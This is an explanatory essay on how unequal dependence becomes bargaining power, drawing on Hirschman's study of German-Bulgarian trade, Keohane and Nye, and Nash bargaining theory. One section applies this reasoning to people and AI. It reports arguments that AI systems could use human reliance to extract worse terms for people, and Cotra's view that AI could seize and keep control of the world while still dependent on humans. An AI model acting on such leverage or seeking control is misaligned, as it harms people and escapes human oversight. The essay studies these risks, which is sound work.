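# Asymmetric Interdependence: How Unequal Dependence Becomes Bargaining Power, Between States and Between People and AI

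## How trade that benefits both sides can give one side power

Asymmetric interdependence is a relationship in which both sides would lose from a break, but one would lose much more. Trade between Germany and Bulgaria just before the Second World War is a well-documented example. In 1938 Germany supplied 52 per cent of Bulgaria's imports and bought 59 per cent of its exports, while Bulgaria supplied 1.5 per cent of Germany's imports and bought 1.1 per cent of its exports. *German-Bulgarian Relations in the Inter-war Period* (Asenova, 2007) takes these figures from Albert Hirschman, the economist who explained in 1945 how a state could turn such an imbalance into power over its partners. Even together, Bulgaria, Yugoslavia, Romania, Greece and Turkey accounted for only between 4 and 13 per cent of German trade during the 1930s.

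Germany and Bulgaria both gained from their trade. By 1939 Germany was buying 67.8 per cent of Bulgaria's agricultural exports, according to Country Studies' *Bulgaria The Interwar Economy*, and Bulgaria could pay for German manufactured goods in non-convertible currency, which helped to raise Bulgarian living standards. But the two governments settled their trade through blocked accounts, without foreign currency, so Bulgaria could not readily spend its German earnings anywhere else.

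Dependence is what a party would lose if the relationship ended, after making the best adjustment it could. A large share of trade is therefore not enough to show dependence. If Bulgarian exporters could have sent the same goods to London at the same price, Bulgaria would have depended little on Germany, despite the 59 per cent share. But they did not have that option. Bulgaria's ruler, Boris, tried to balance the German trade by selling more to Britain and France, and Country Studies reports that he found little interest in either country.

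What a party gets if no agreement is reached is its fallback. Some invented numbers show how the two ideas fit together. Suppose the trade is worth 100 a year to each country. Without Germany, and after finding the best replacement buyers and suppliers it can, Bulgaria ends up with 40. Its fallback is then 40 and its dependence is 60. Germany can replace nearly everything it bought from Bulgaria and ends up with 95, so its dependence is only 5. (This assumes that the two simply stop trading. If one of them can also do the other harm, the other's fallback is lower still.)

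Leverage is the ability to obtain a concession by threatening to withhold something or inflict a loss. In the example, Germany can threaten Bulgaria with a loss of 60 and would lose only 5 by carrying out the threat, so Bulgaria has every reason to believe it. Bulgaria could make the same threat, but it would lose 60 to inflict a loss of 5. Germany's power comes from Bulgaria's gains from trade, because if Bulgaria gained nothing from selling to Germany, Germany would have nothing to withhold. Pointing out that both sides are better off therefore doesn't answer a worry about power.

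The imbalance can grow over time. The smaller country's farmers plant what the large partner buys, its factories install the partner's machines, and its dealings with other countries lapse. If it loses that partner after ten years, it may end up poorer than if the trade had never begun, because it cannot return to the economy it had before.

### Dependence, better terms and coercion

People discussing cases like this one often conflate three claims: that Bulgaria depended on Germany, that Germany could therefore get better terms, and that Germany would therefore coerce it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

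A country can become dependent on another without anyone having planned it. Bulgaria's dependence on Germany is hard to dispute, but it is less clear whether Germany engineered it. In *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, Ritschl (2001) traces south-eastern Europe's earlier dependence on Germany partly to the collapse of the region's trade with the Soviet Union. After he adjusted the figures, the regional pattern of trade looked much like that of 1913, two decades before the Nazis took power.

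The case that Germany used its position to get better terms is weaker than one might expect. Ritschl used archival records of Germany's foreign exchange balances for 1938–40 to test the view, which Hirschman shared, that Nazi trade policy exploited the smaller European countries before the war. He found that trade policy alone had only a small effect. That fits the reports of rising living standards in Bulgaria, though Asenova treats it as an open question how the trade agreements affected Bulgaria's terms of trade (the price of its exports relative to its imports).

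Germany could have had leverage and still gained little on prices, since it may have wanted something other than cheap goods. In a separate study comparing the German economic sphere of the 1930s with the later Soviet trading bloc, Asenova argues that both powers gave small states economic benefits so that those states would accept their authority, and that Germany moved from this soft power to hard power and economic exploitation during the war. If this is right, the good terms helped the dependence grow, and Bulgarians in 1935 could not have learned much from them about how Germany would behave later.

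The most suggestive evidence of coercion is that Bulgaria entered the Second World War as Germany's ally. Asenova presents the alliance as an outgrowth of economic dependence. The order of events fits that explanation, but it also fits others. Bulgaria was politically isolated after the First World War, which pushed it towards Germany independently of trade. Dependence can also lead to alliance without threats. The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner, whose framework Asenova adopts, calls this entrapment: firms and officials whose fortunes depend on the larger partner gradually come to want what that partner wants. An outside observer would find it hard to tell a government that gave in to pressure from one whose interests had changed, and even harder to tell either from one that had shared Germany's aims from the start.

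Exploitation of the smaller countries is beyond doubt only where soldiers were involved, and Ritschl concludes that it generally began with military occupation and was then on a massive scale. So although the 1930s are good evidence that lopsided dependence can arise from trade that both sides want, they are much poorer evidence that such dependence is enough to exploit the weaker side without military force.

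A state can use trade as leverage even if it did not build its trading position for that purpose. In *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, the economist points to the Trump administration's use of tariffs and export controls to make other countries invest in the United States or give American firms favoured access to their markets. He adds that the administration inherited the large market and lead in high technology that it was exploiting, whereas Nazi Germany had deliberately shaped its trade to increase its influence.

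The same episode also shows that an attempt to coerce a dependent country can fail if that country is able to retaliate. China answered American tariffs and export controls with tariffs, export controls on critical minerals and restrictions on investment, and the two governments then negotiated a truce. Eichengreen notes that Hirschman paid little attention to retaliation because the countries Germany targeted were in no position to attempt it. To judge how much one party can extract from a dependent partner, we also need to know what that party stands to lose.

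### Why trade is supposed to prevent war

An older and more hopeful view of economic ties, the commercial peace thesis, holds that trade makes war less likely because war would destroy the gains from trade. Montesquieu held in the eighteenth century that commerce leads naturally to peace, and in 1909 the British writer Norman Angell argued that war between industrial countries had become so costly that nobody could profit from it. Later versions add that exporters and investors lobby their governments against war, and that conquest has less appeal when a country can buy what it would otherwise have to seize. The thesis still has defenders. United Nations University's *Trade Not Troops* reports a statistical analysis of more than a century of conflicts, which found that economic interdependence was the strongest predictor of peace between states.

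The thesis relies on fear of loss, and in an unequal relationship that fear is unequal too. If trade between Germany and Bulgaria had stopped in 1938, Bulgaria would have lost more than half of its foreign trade and Germany between one and two per cent. The prospect of losing this trade did not restrain Germany, but it gave Bulgaria a strong reason to avoid a quarrel, if necessary by giving way.

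A pair of countries like this may well stay at peace, and a researcher counting wars would record that as support for the thesis without learning on what terms the two countries live together. Peace in which one side concedes whatever the other asks differs from peace between equals who would both suffer from a fight. It also may not last, since a side that expects ever worse terms has a motive to break away while it still can.

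However, a strong party that profits from a relationship has some reason not to disrupt it. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, borrows this point from research on rising powers. If the two sides have a productive trading relationship, the rising side may have less reason to try to renegotiate. The argument is sound, but its strength depends on how much the rising side still gains from the trade.

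### The same question about people and AI

Goldstein, a philosopher, raises the point because he is asking about people and AI. AI systems depend on people to make their chips, maintain the buildings they run in and supply their power. People in turn are handing AI a growing share of their work and decisions. If each needs the other, perhaps the relationship will stay good for both. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, finds versions of this hope among economists, heads of AI companies and legal scholars. The hope closely resembles the commercial peace thesis, and it faces the same difficulty if one side comes to need the other much less.

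In Mohseni's argument, AI can be a party to a bargain if AI systems act as if they pursue goals, these goals can differ from what their developers intended, and each side's actions affect the other. The argument requires no claim about what goes on inside the systems. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the other party is whoever controls it, and much the same questions arise about those people.

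AI would be self-sufficient if it could maintain and extend itself, including its chips, power and machines, without human work. But people may come to rely on AI faster than AI stops relying on people. If so, well before AI is self-sufficient, AI or the people who control it might be able to use that reliance to obtain terms that people would otherwise refuse.

Reliance on AI could plausibly keep growing without anyone choosing it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) includes a model in which people can either bear a burden to keep the ability to manage without AI, or avoid that burden and suffer when AI fails. The share of independent people that does best over the long run is the chance of a failure within a human generation divided by the size of the burden, up to 100 per cent. If the burden is 0.3 and the chance of failure is 6 per cent, that share is a fifth. If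 AI becomes more reliable and the chance falls to 3 per cent, the share falls to a tenth. Greater reliability thus leaves fewer people able to do without AI, and a population that cannot do without AI is badly placed to impose penalties on it. In the model, though, when more generations of AI fit into one human generation, there are more chances for something to fail, so independence becomes more worthwhile.

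Reliance of this sort changes what people would fall back on. The pre-AI baseline is how well off people were before advanced AI. Their fallback is how well off they would be if relations with AI broke down tomorrow, and it may be worse than the baseline. People may have lost skills in the meantime, just as Bulgaria might have lost its other markets. Mohseni adds that people could lose by fighting, or because AI outbids them for land, energy and materials. Since a bargain guarantees each side only its fallback, people and AI could reach a peaceful agreement that both prefer to a breakdown but that leaves people worse off than before AI existed. Mohseni also treats AI's independence from people and its bargaining strength as separate, so there is no reason to assume that AI would gain both at the same time.

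The question of when AI systems could become self-sufficient has received more attention. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposes a test of whether AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power plants, mine quartz, etch chips and build the robots that do all this. Cotra also thinks AI systems could plausibly take and keep control of the world before passing this test, while they still depend on people for key physical tasks.

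Forecasts of when AI will be self-sufficient differ widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Her co-author, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. They disagree mainly about the physical world. Lee doubts that robots will soon match the human hand or run for years without constant repair, and he thinks chip factories depend heavily on knowledge nobody has written down. Cotra thinks robots mainly lack more capable AI, and she expects AI to learn the unwritten knowledge through training and experiment.

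They agree that weaker milestones would come earlier. Lee can imagine AI making all the high-level decisions while people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. He thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or longer before robots could replace those people, but he thinks, or at least hopes, that people would not put up with it. He also thinks such a society would need tens of millions of human workers, while Cotra finds it plausible that thousands would be enough. Lee's longer timeline is only partly reassuring here, because although people would keep something that AI needs for decades longer, their own reliance on AI could also be turned against them during those decades.

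## What makes a trading partner hard to do without

Germany could find other suppliers for nearly everything it bought from Bulgaria, while Bulgaria had no other buyers for more than half of its exports. In the second chapter of *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Hirschman tried to explain how such differences arise. He was a refugee from Nazi Germany and wrote the book in California in 1941 and 1942. According to Alacevich (2024), in *Economic Responses to Nazi Aggression in Europe*, he hoped that an analysis of economic aggression would help planners avoid the mistakes that followed the First World War. His theory concerns states, but little of it applies only to them. Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, observes that Hirschman's account of dependence still makes sense if one replaces "trade" with "interaction".

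### Supplies and influence

Hirschman distinguished two ways in which trade can make a state more powerful, one of which he called the supply effect. Trade brings a country goods that it lacks or would find costly to make, and if these include oil, rubber and metal ores, the country can fight better than it could on its own resources. But war can cut off these supplies, so a government that wants this benefit might build up stockpiles, import war materials in preference to consumer goods, or buy from neighbours and allies, whose deliveries are more likely to continue. Eichengreen sees the supply effect today in stockpiles of rare earths and in friendshoring, the practice of moving trade and investment to reliable partners.

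The influence effect is the power a country gains because its partners fear losing its trade. Hirschman traced it to a sovereign government's right to interrupt trade. A single German grain importer that stopped buying from Bulgaria would have lost business to its competitors and done Bulgaria little harm, but the German government could stop all the importers at once. The influence effect can get a government what it wants in peacetime, while the supply effect is useful in war or in threats of war.

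Because Hirschman traced the trouble to governments' power to interrupt trade, he proposed taking that power away from them through an attack on national economic sovereignty itself. Alacevich does not find the proposal credible, because Hirschman never explained how to enforce it. Hirschman admitted decades later that he had called on a deus ex machina. He also described a world in which free trade would go with peaceful relations. Unlike the trading world of the 1930s, it would contain many states with similar trade volumes, similar economic weight and similarly varied production, and none of them would hold a monopoly.

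### What a country loses when trade stops

A country gains from trade if its imports are worth more to it than the goods it could have made at home with the labour and capital that went into its exports. Economists had long treated this gain as the case for trade. Hirschman pointed out that it is also what the country would lose if trade stopped, and called it "nothing but another expression for the total impoverishment" that would follow. An estimate of how much Bulgaria gains from trade with Germany is therefore also an estimate of how much a German embargo would hurt it.

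A state that demands better prices from a trading partner gives up some influence over it. Suppose that trade with Germany makes Bulgaria 60 better off, and Germany then obtains price cuts worth 20. Bulgaria would now lose only 40 if the trade stopped. A government that wants influence more than income may do better to leave its partner a generous share of the gains.

A country's gain from trade equals its potential loss only if we measure the gain against what the country would have if the trade stopped today. The gain can be different when compared with a world in which the trade had never begun. Suppose Bulgaria earns 100 with German trade and would have earned 55 if that trade had never started. After ten years of growing crops for Germany, it would earn only 40 if the trade stopped. Bulgaria has therefore gained 45 from the trade but would lose 60 without it. The extra 15 comes from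 reorganising its economy around one partner.

Hirschman added a second factor, the length and pain of adjustment, because the total gain from trade does not show how quickly a country could recover from losing it. Workers and capital do not move from making exports to making substitutes for lost imports as smoothly as they do in simple models of trade. A vineyard cannot be turned into a steelworks, and a miner may need years to learn another occupation. Suppose losing a partner would eventually leave each of two countries 5 units a year poorer. One reaches that level within six months, while the other loses 30 units in the first year and 20 in the second. The slower country has much more to fear, especially if its government would face an election before things improved. Adjustment tends to be easier in a country with varied industries, so a state that seeks influence has a reason to trade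 with countries that have few industries and to discourage them from developing new ones.

Trade also creates vested interests, which was Hirschman's third factor. A loss that is small for a nation may fall almost entirely on one region or industry. If a crop makes up 2 per cent of national income and the growers sell all of it to one foreign country, they will lobby hard for good relations with that country's government. People in the rest of the economy have much less reason to organise against them. The growers will lobby even if the foreign government never threatens anyone, which is one way the entrapment Kirshner describes can begin.

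### What makes a partner hard to replace

A country can gain a great deal from trade without depending on any one partner, as Baldwin notes in discussing Adam Smith's account of specialisation. Suppose a country's steel industry is worth 30 to it and relies on imported coal. If two suppliers offer the same coal at the same price, and either could meet the whole demand, the country depends on neither, although it would lose 30 if both left. Now suppose it gets coal from one partner and iron ore from another, and cannot replace either. It would lose the whole 30 if either partner left. The sum of a country's dependence on each partner can therefore be much smaller or much larger than its total gain from trade.

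Hirschman paid close attention to each partner's share of a country's total trade. The same goods made up most of Bulgaria's exports and a tiny part of Germany's imports only because Germany traded so much more in total. A seller that has to find new markets for more than half of its exports will probably have to cut its prices, while a buyer looking for one or two per cent of its supplies will hardly affect the market.

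Hirschman therefore expected states that seek power to steer their trade towards small countries, and he built an index to measure this preference. Another of his indexes measures how concentrated a country's trade is. It squares each partner's percentage share, adds up the squares and takes the square root. A country with ten equal partners scores about 32. A country that does 52 per cent of its trade with one partner and 4 per cent with each of twelve others scores about 54, and a country with a single partner scores 100.

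Specialised products make a partner harder to replace even if its share of trade is small. A factory may run on machines that take only one manufacturer's parts, or a farmer may grow a crop that only one country's mills buy. A state that seeks influence can sell things that nobody else makes, or encourage its partners to produce things that nobody else will buy.

Bilateral deals have a similar effect. Because Bulgaria's blocked earnings were of little use outside Germany, selling more to Germany committed it to buying more from Germany, and a break would have put any unspent balance at risk. (Hirschman also considered goods that have to cross another country's territory, an early version of the modern chokepoint.)

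### German trade policy in the 1930s

Hirschman's main example was Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. Germany paid more than world prices for the region's farm goods, which raised its partners' gains from the trade but also made Germany harder to replace. If the world price for a tonne of wheat was 100 and Germany paid 130, a grower who lost the German market would lose 30 a tonne even if London bought the whole crop at the world price. After a few years, rents and planting decisions would reflect the higher price, and the grower might not be able to cover costs at 100.

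These prices were less generous than they looked. Germany charged more than world prices for its manufactures, and the official exchange rate overvalued the mark. *L'Europe du sud-est dans la politique économique du Troisième Reich (1933–1939)* argues that governments accepted this rate because they had little choice. Western European powers had little interest in trading with Hungary, Romania or Yugoslavia and would not offer agreements like Germany's. Hungarian wheat, Romanian fuel and Yugoslav minerals went first of all to Germany, even while it was behind on its payments. A creditor in this position has an extra reason to avoid a quarrel, since it could lose the money it is owed as well as the market.

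In remarks from 1940 that Alacevich quotes, the economist Jacob Viner reported that most Balkan governments were satisfied with their German trade for the first two or three years. But as Germany took more of their exports, he said, it pressed for better terms and then for some control over what they produced, pushing them away from manufactures and towards the food and raw materials it needed. Viner had heard similar accounts from representatives of smaller European countries at a conference in Norway in August 1939. Hirschman's theory implies that if Germany wanted to keep its influence, it would resist its partners' industrialisation, because a country with its own factories needs fewer German goods and can adjust to a break in trade more easily.

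Ritschl's finding that trade policy alone did little to exploit these countries is hard to reconcile with part of Viner's account. If Germany exploited its partners once they had become dependent, the evidence should appear in the years Ritschl studied. Perhaps Viner's informants were describing demands that were never met, or demands about production that would have little effect on foreign exchange balances. Asenova argues that the small state had more room to act than scholars usually assume.

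Hirschman's theory also risks explaining too much, because a supporter can read generous terms as an effort to build dependence and harsh terms as an effort to exploit it. Evidence that terms got worse as dependence grew would favour the theory much more strongly than either observation alone, but for prices, at least, that evidence is weak.

Hirschman cautioned that the German pattern need not have come from a plan. A government short of foreign currency has reason anyway to trade with countries that accept its goods as payment. Before the war, he had rejected the idea that exchange controls and bilateral deals were natural products of dictatorship. He observed that Fascist Italy was among the last countries to adopt exchange controls, and that Britain did much to spread bilateral agreements.

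Later research supports this caution but finds planning of another kind. In *Imperial Institutions*, Gross (2010) traces the plan for a German-led economic bloc to businessmen and academics in the 1920s, before the Nazis took power. They thought the German market was too small to compete with those of the United States and the British Empire, and they wanted secure supplies and a protected export market. German trade fairs, research institutes and business associations trained merchants in south-eastern Europe, cultivated local elites and lobbied local governments.

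Many of the people behind this mainly wanted stable markets for their industries, though it looks a lot like a deliberate effort to create vested interests. They also planned to develop the region's economies, as long as these complemented German industry, so it is too simple to say that Germany held its neighbours back. But influence that grows out of ordinary commerce can later serve a government with different aims. Gross finds that after 1938 the same organisations lost much of their freedom and eventually helped to turn the region's resources to the Nazi war effort.

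### Sensitivity and vulnerability

Hirschman treated the pain of adjustment as one source of influence. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished more sharply between sensitivity, the harm a disruption does before a country changes its policies, and vulnerability, the harm that remains after it has changed them. The main examples in their *Interdependence in World Politics* (1977), the opening chapter of their book *Power and Interdependence*, come from the oil shocks of the 1970s.

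In one example, two countries each import 35 per cent of their oil. Suppose each uses 100 million barrels a year, and so imports 35 million, and exporters raise the price by $10 a barrel. Each country's import bill rises by $350 million a year, so the two are equally sensitive to the increase. One of them can open new domestic fields within two years and produce the oil for $3 a barrel more than it used to pay for imports, which cuts its extra cost to $105 million a year. The other has no new fields to open and no affordable substitute, so it keeps paying the extra $350 million. The exporters can keep charging the second country the higher price, but they will lose the first as a customer unless they come down to within $3 of the old price.

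The country that suffers most at first may turn out to be less vulnerable than others. Keohane and Nye sketch a case in which the most sensitive of three countries adopts an effective policy and gets rid of nearly all the cost, while a less sensitive country remains exposed. Natural resources only partly explain such differences. A government also has to agree on a policy and persuade people to bear its costs, and disagreement at home slowed American efforts to reform energy policy after 1973.

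Vulnerability is much the same as dependence. Keohane and Nye expect a partner's vulnerability to give a state more power than the partner's sensitivity does, because a partner that can easily change its policies will do so once someone tries to exploit its sensitivity. But sensitivity can still give a state considerable influence in the short run, or for longer if international rules prevent the partner from changing course.

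The grain trade between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1972 to 1975 shows why the distinction matters. Soviet purchases drove American grain prices up sharply, so the American economy was sensitive to them. But if the trade had stopped, the United States could have stored the grain, sold it more cheaply at home or sent it abroad as food aid, while the Soviet Union would have had to slaughter livestock and reduce meat consumption. Keohane and Nye conclude that the American government could use the trade in political bargaining, but only as long as interest groups that wanted to export more didn't take control of policy. Vested interests can form in the less dependent country too, and make it harder to carry out a threat to stop trading.

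Keohane and Nye treated unequal dependence as only a first approximation of each side's bargaining advantage, because the weaker side may care more about the issue and be willing to suffer more for it. Hirschman also came to stress this point in 1978.

### Why the volume of trade is a poor measure

Baldwin agreed that sensitivity and vulnerability differ but objected to calling both interdependence. He argued that people discussing world affairs had for centuries used "dependence" to mean relying on something that would be hard to do without. He found a seventeenth-century reference in the Oxford English Dictionary to the effects of depending on foreign countries for hemp. In this sense, dependence is the opportunity cost of ending a relationship, or what a party would give up by moving to its best alternative. Baldwin credited Hirschman with stating this precisely in 1945 and complained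 that later scholars kept presenting it as new.

He suggested that someone who lives within walking distance of ten drugstores would not feel dependent on any one of them, but someone with only one drugstore within fifty miles probably would, even if the two people spent the same amount at their drugstore.

Sensitivity and dependence can even move in opposite directions, for a reason Baldwin takes from the economist Richard Cooper. When a country can easily switch between foreign and domestic goods, its trade responds strongly to small price changes, but each dollar of that trade is also worth less to it. A researcher who treated highly responsive trade as a sign of dependence could rank countries in reverse order of dependence.

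The volume of trade is also misleading because it measures what a country pays for its imports, and the country may value them at far more than that. Suppose a country needs 10 units of a metal whatever the price, and imports them at 1 each. Losing the imports would cost it 1 if domestic producers could supply the metal at 1.1 per unit, and 40 if they had to charge 5. The trade statistics would show imports worth 10 in both cases.

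Keohane and Nye similarly compare a country that imports all its oil with one that imports furs, jewellery and perfume of the same value. They also warn that the United States was not necessarily vulnerable just because it imported about 85 per cent of its bauxite, the ore from which aluminium comes. Its vulnerability depended on how long it would take to obtain substitutes and how much they would cost. The same warning applies to openness, the ratio of a country's trade to its national income, and to Hirschman's own concentration index. A high score on either is a reason to look for dependence, but it does not establish it.

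Dependence can also change while the volume of exchange stays the same. Norman Angell told a story about two men in a leaking boat far from shore, one rowing and the other bailing. When the rower threatened to throw the bailer overboard, the bailer replied that the rower would then drown too. If we give the rower a life jacket, the men still exchange as much rowing and bailing as before, but the rower could now carry out the threat and survive.

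Baldwin also disagreed with Keohane and Nye about whether interdependence has to benefit both sides. Keohane and Nye thought it doesn't, since two countries in an arms race might both be happy to end all contact. Baldwin replied that either country could stop at any time, and keeps going because it expects stopping to be worse. He seems right about dependence, since even an unpleasant relationship can be worse to end than to keep.

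Nobody can directly observe dependence when it is defined as an opportunity cost, so one has to estimate what would happen if the relationship broke. There is also no general way to add up a country's dependence across different matters, because some of the losses may be political or cultural and have no agreed price. Baldwin therefore asks anyone who calls a country dependent to specify on whom and for what. The United States might depend on Saudi Arabia for oil, for instance, but not in arms control talks.

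Being specific also helps to avoid a circular argument. If Japan depends on Saudi Arabia for oil, by definition Saudi Arabia can hurt Japan by cutting off the oil, and we learn nothing by calling this power. Whether Saudi Arabia could use that ability to change Japan's position on the Arab–Israeli conflict is a separate question, which evidence could help answer. That evidence may be hard to find, because Japan might change its position to please Saudi Arabia without being asked, leaving no threat for a historian to discover.

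## How a worse fallback lowers a party's share of the gains

If one country can hurt another by ending their trade, it may be able to demand a larger share of what the trade yields. Bargaining theory is an attempt to work out how much larger. The mathematician John Nash first developed its best-known model as an undergraduate, in a paper for a course in international economics, as Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues recount in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994). When he published the model in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), he named state trading between two nations as one of the situations it covered.

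### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash assumed that two rational bargainers know each other's preferences and are equally skilled. He set out conditions that their agreement should meet. They should not settle on one deal if another would make both better off. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. Removing deals they would not have chosen should not change their choice. The agreement also should not depend on the units used to measure each side's satisfaction.

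Only one rule meets all these conditions. For each possible deal, subtract each side's fallback from what the deal would give it, and multiply the two gains together. The bargainers choose the deal with the largest product:

(A's payoff − A's fallback) × (B's payoff − B's fallback)

To prove this, Nash rescaled the units, which make no difference to the result, so that the deal with the largest product gives each side a gain of 1. No other deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the bargainers could agree on a lottery between it and the first deal that had a larger product. All the possible deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which a gain of 1 each is the best that two identical bargainers could do. They would choose that deal from the larger set, so they should still choose it when the extra deals are unavailable.

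Suppose a relationship between A and B yields 100 a year, which they can divide as they like. Without an agreement, A gets 40 and B gets 10. An agreement is therefore worth 50 more than the two fallbacks together, and the two sides are bargaining over this surplus. If an extra unit is worth the same to each side however much it already has, Nash's rule splits the surplus equally. Each side gets 25 on top of its fallback, so A ends up with 65 and B with 35. The product of their gains is 25 × 25, or 625, while a split of 70 and 30 would give 30 × 20, or 600.

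Now suppose that B runs down its stocks and its fallback drops to 0. The surplus rises to 60, each side gains 30, and the split becomes 70 and 30. B is 5 a year worse off, although the relationship produces no more than before. Whenever B's fallback falls by one unit, half a unit moves from B to A. (The sociologist Richard Emerson put a similar idea into an equation, in which A's power over B equals B's dependence on A.)

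Bargainers are not always equally skilled or patient, so later versions of the model give each side a bargaining weight, which is its share of the surplus. If A's weight is 0.75, A gets three quarters of the surplus of 50, so A ends up with 77.5 and B with 22.5. If B's fallback then drops from 10 to 0, B loses 7.5, compared with 5 when the weights are equal.

| Case | A's fallback | B's fallback | A's weight | Surplus | A gets | B gets |
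|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 10 | 0.5 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| B's fallback drops | 40 | 0 | 0.5 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| Both fallbacks drop by 10 | 30 | 0 | 0.5 | 70 | 65 | 35 |
| A has more weight | 40 | 10 | 0.75 | 50 | 77.5 | 22.5 |
| A has more weight and B's fallback drops | 40 | 0 | 0.75 | 60 | 85 | 15 |

At the starting point, a break would cost A 25 and B 25, so the two are equally dependent under Nash's split despite their very different fallbacks. If custom had given each of them 50, for example, a break would cost A 10 and B 40, and A could use this imbalance to push for 65. But as A's share grew, A would have more to lose and B less, which is why Hirschman's theory implies that a state gives up influence when it takes better prices. With a weight of 0.75, A would be the more dependent of the two, since a break would cost it 37.5 and B 12.5.

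In the invented figures for Germany and Bulgaria, the trade was worth 100 to each country, and their fallbacks were 95 and 40. Nash's rule would give each country its fallback plus half the surplus of 65, which comes to 127.5 for Germany and 72.5 for Bulgaria. Germany could then demand price changes or other concessions worth 27.5 a year. Ritschl's finding that German trade policy did little to exploit the smaller countries suggests that Germany took its gains in some other form, or that the model leaves out something important.

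### Threats that make a fallback worse

In Nash's 1950 model, neither side can change the fallbacks. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the model to let both sides make threats. In the version described by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein's survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989), each side first announces what it will do if the talks fail, and must do it if they do. These announcements determine the fallbacks, and the two sides then bargain as before.

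Suppose A can blockade B's ports, and that doing so would make A lose 10 and B lose 30. If A commits to the blockade unless they reach a deal, the fallbacks become 30 for A and −20 for B, and the split moves from 65 and 35 to 75 and 25 without A having to carry out the blockade. But if B can threaten to seize A's property in return, making A lose another 15 and B another 5, the fallbacks become 15 for A and −25 for B, and the split is 70 and 30. B's ability to retaliate recovers half of what it lost to the blockade threat, which may help explain why China could negotiate a truce with the United States, while Germany's trading partners in the 1930s had little to bargain with.

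In this example, a party gains by threatening an action that would hurt the other side more than itself. But A might not want to carry out the threat. If the talks failed, A would get 40 without the blockade and only 30 with it, so B has reason to suspect a bluff. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein caution that Nash's result is meaningful only if the threats are real commitments, and they share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubts about how often people can make such commitments. The problem may be smaller between parties that deal with each other repeatedly. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015), Abreu and Pearce extended Nash's reasoning to repeated dealings with contracts and found that enforcing threats was much less of a problem there.

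A party's fallback can also get worse without any threat, as when farmers plant for a single foreign market or people lose skills they have handed over to AI. A stronger party may gain as much by waiting for this as by imposing a blockade, and it doesn't have to convince anyone that it would carry out a threat that also hurts itself.

### When an outside option matters

Talks can drag on without agreement, an outside event can end them, or one side can leave for good and deal with someone else. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986) that the fallback to use in Nash's solution depends on which of these the bargainers have in mind. They modelled bargaining as a series of offers and counter-offers, in one version giving the two sides a reason to settle because they lose by waiting, and in the other because the talks might break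 down at any moment. Both versions approach Nash's solution when these pressures are slight, but with different fallbacks.

If the parties settle to avoid delay, their fallbacks are what they receive while the dispute lasts. For a union and an employer, these would be the workers' income and the firm's profits during a strike. If the parties settle because they fear that talks will break down, their fallbacks are what they would have after a breakdown. A party's outside option is what it could get by choosing to leave, and it affects the bargain differently.

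In the example where B would get 35, the deal does not change if B can leave and get 30 elsewhere. B would be worse off if it left, so A can ignore a threat to do so. If B can get 45 elsewhere, A has to offer 45 to keep it. A will do this because the remaining 55 is still better than its fallback of 40, but it has no reason to offer more. Economists call this the outside option principle. An outside option sets a minimum for what a party will accept, and it has no effect if the party would have got more anyway.

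Before this work, economists often treated an outside option as a fallback. If B's exit is worth 30, that method leaves a surplus of 30 to divide and gives B 45 instead of 35. If the exit is worth 45, it gives B 52.5 instead of 45. The method therefore overestimates how much B gains from finding another partner.

The same point complicates the example of Germany and Bulgaria. Bulgaria's 40 is what it would earn after finding the best replacement buyers. If it can turn to those buyers only by giving up the German trade for good, the 40 is an outside option, and Bulgaria's fallback is what it earns while the two governments are in dispute. Suppose Bulgaria earns 20 during a dispute and Germany earns 90. Nash's rule would then give Bulgaria 65. A stockpile that helped Bulgaria sit out a dispute would raise its share, but slightly better offers from London would not. Germany would also gain nothing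 by cutting Bulgaria off from the replacement buyers, because Bulgaria would not give up 65 for 40.

The principle depends on the order of events. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein assume that B can leave only after turning down an offer from A, which gives A a last chance to keep B. This is roughly how people haggle face to face. If B can instead make an offer and leave as soon as A refuses, as it might over the telephone, B can present its offer as final. The theory then allows several outcomes, because A may or may not believe that the offer is final. Whether the principle applies to governments therefore depends partly on whether each side would get a chance to improve its offer before the other left. The survey also mentions a bargaining model by Harsanyi and Selten that leads to very different conclusions about outside options.

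### How people bargain in experiments

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested the principle in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989). They compared two predictions about how people would bargain when they could go elsewhere. The older one gives a bargainer the value of their outside option plus half of the remaining surplus. The other says an outside option has no effect unless the bargainer would otherwise take it. The second prediction performed better. In the example above, this would mean that B gets closer to 35 than 45 when its exit is worth 30.

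Sloof's experiment in *Opting Out* (2005) compared bargaining in bazaars and "high-tech markets". In a bazaar, only the person who rejects an offer can then leave, while in a high-tech market the person who made the offer can leave too. In theory, this makes threats to delay pointless, so whoever makes the first offer should get significantly more. The results agreed with the theory once Sloof allowed for a sizeable group of participants who disliked unequal outcomes.

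Such people may be one reason bargainers often gain less from a strong position than the theory predicts. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm* (2017), Anbarci and Feltovich compared bargaining in which both people make a demand at the same time with bargaining that has no set procedure. Participants earned their fallbacks, whereas in most earlier experiments researchers had assigned them, and participants might have regarded them as undeserved. About a quarter of the time, one person's fallback was worth more than half of the total. If two people are dividing 100 and one of them can have 60 without a deal, that person would lose by agreeing to an equal split. Even so, participants responded less to their bargaining positions than the theory predicts.

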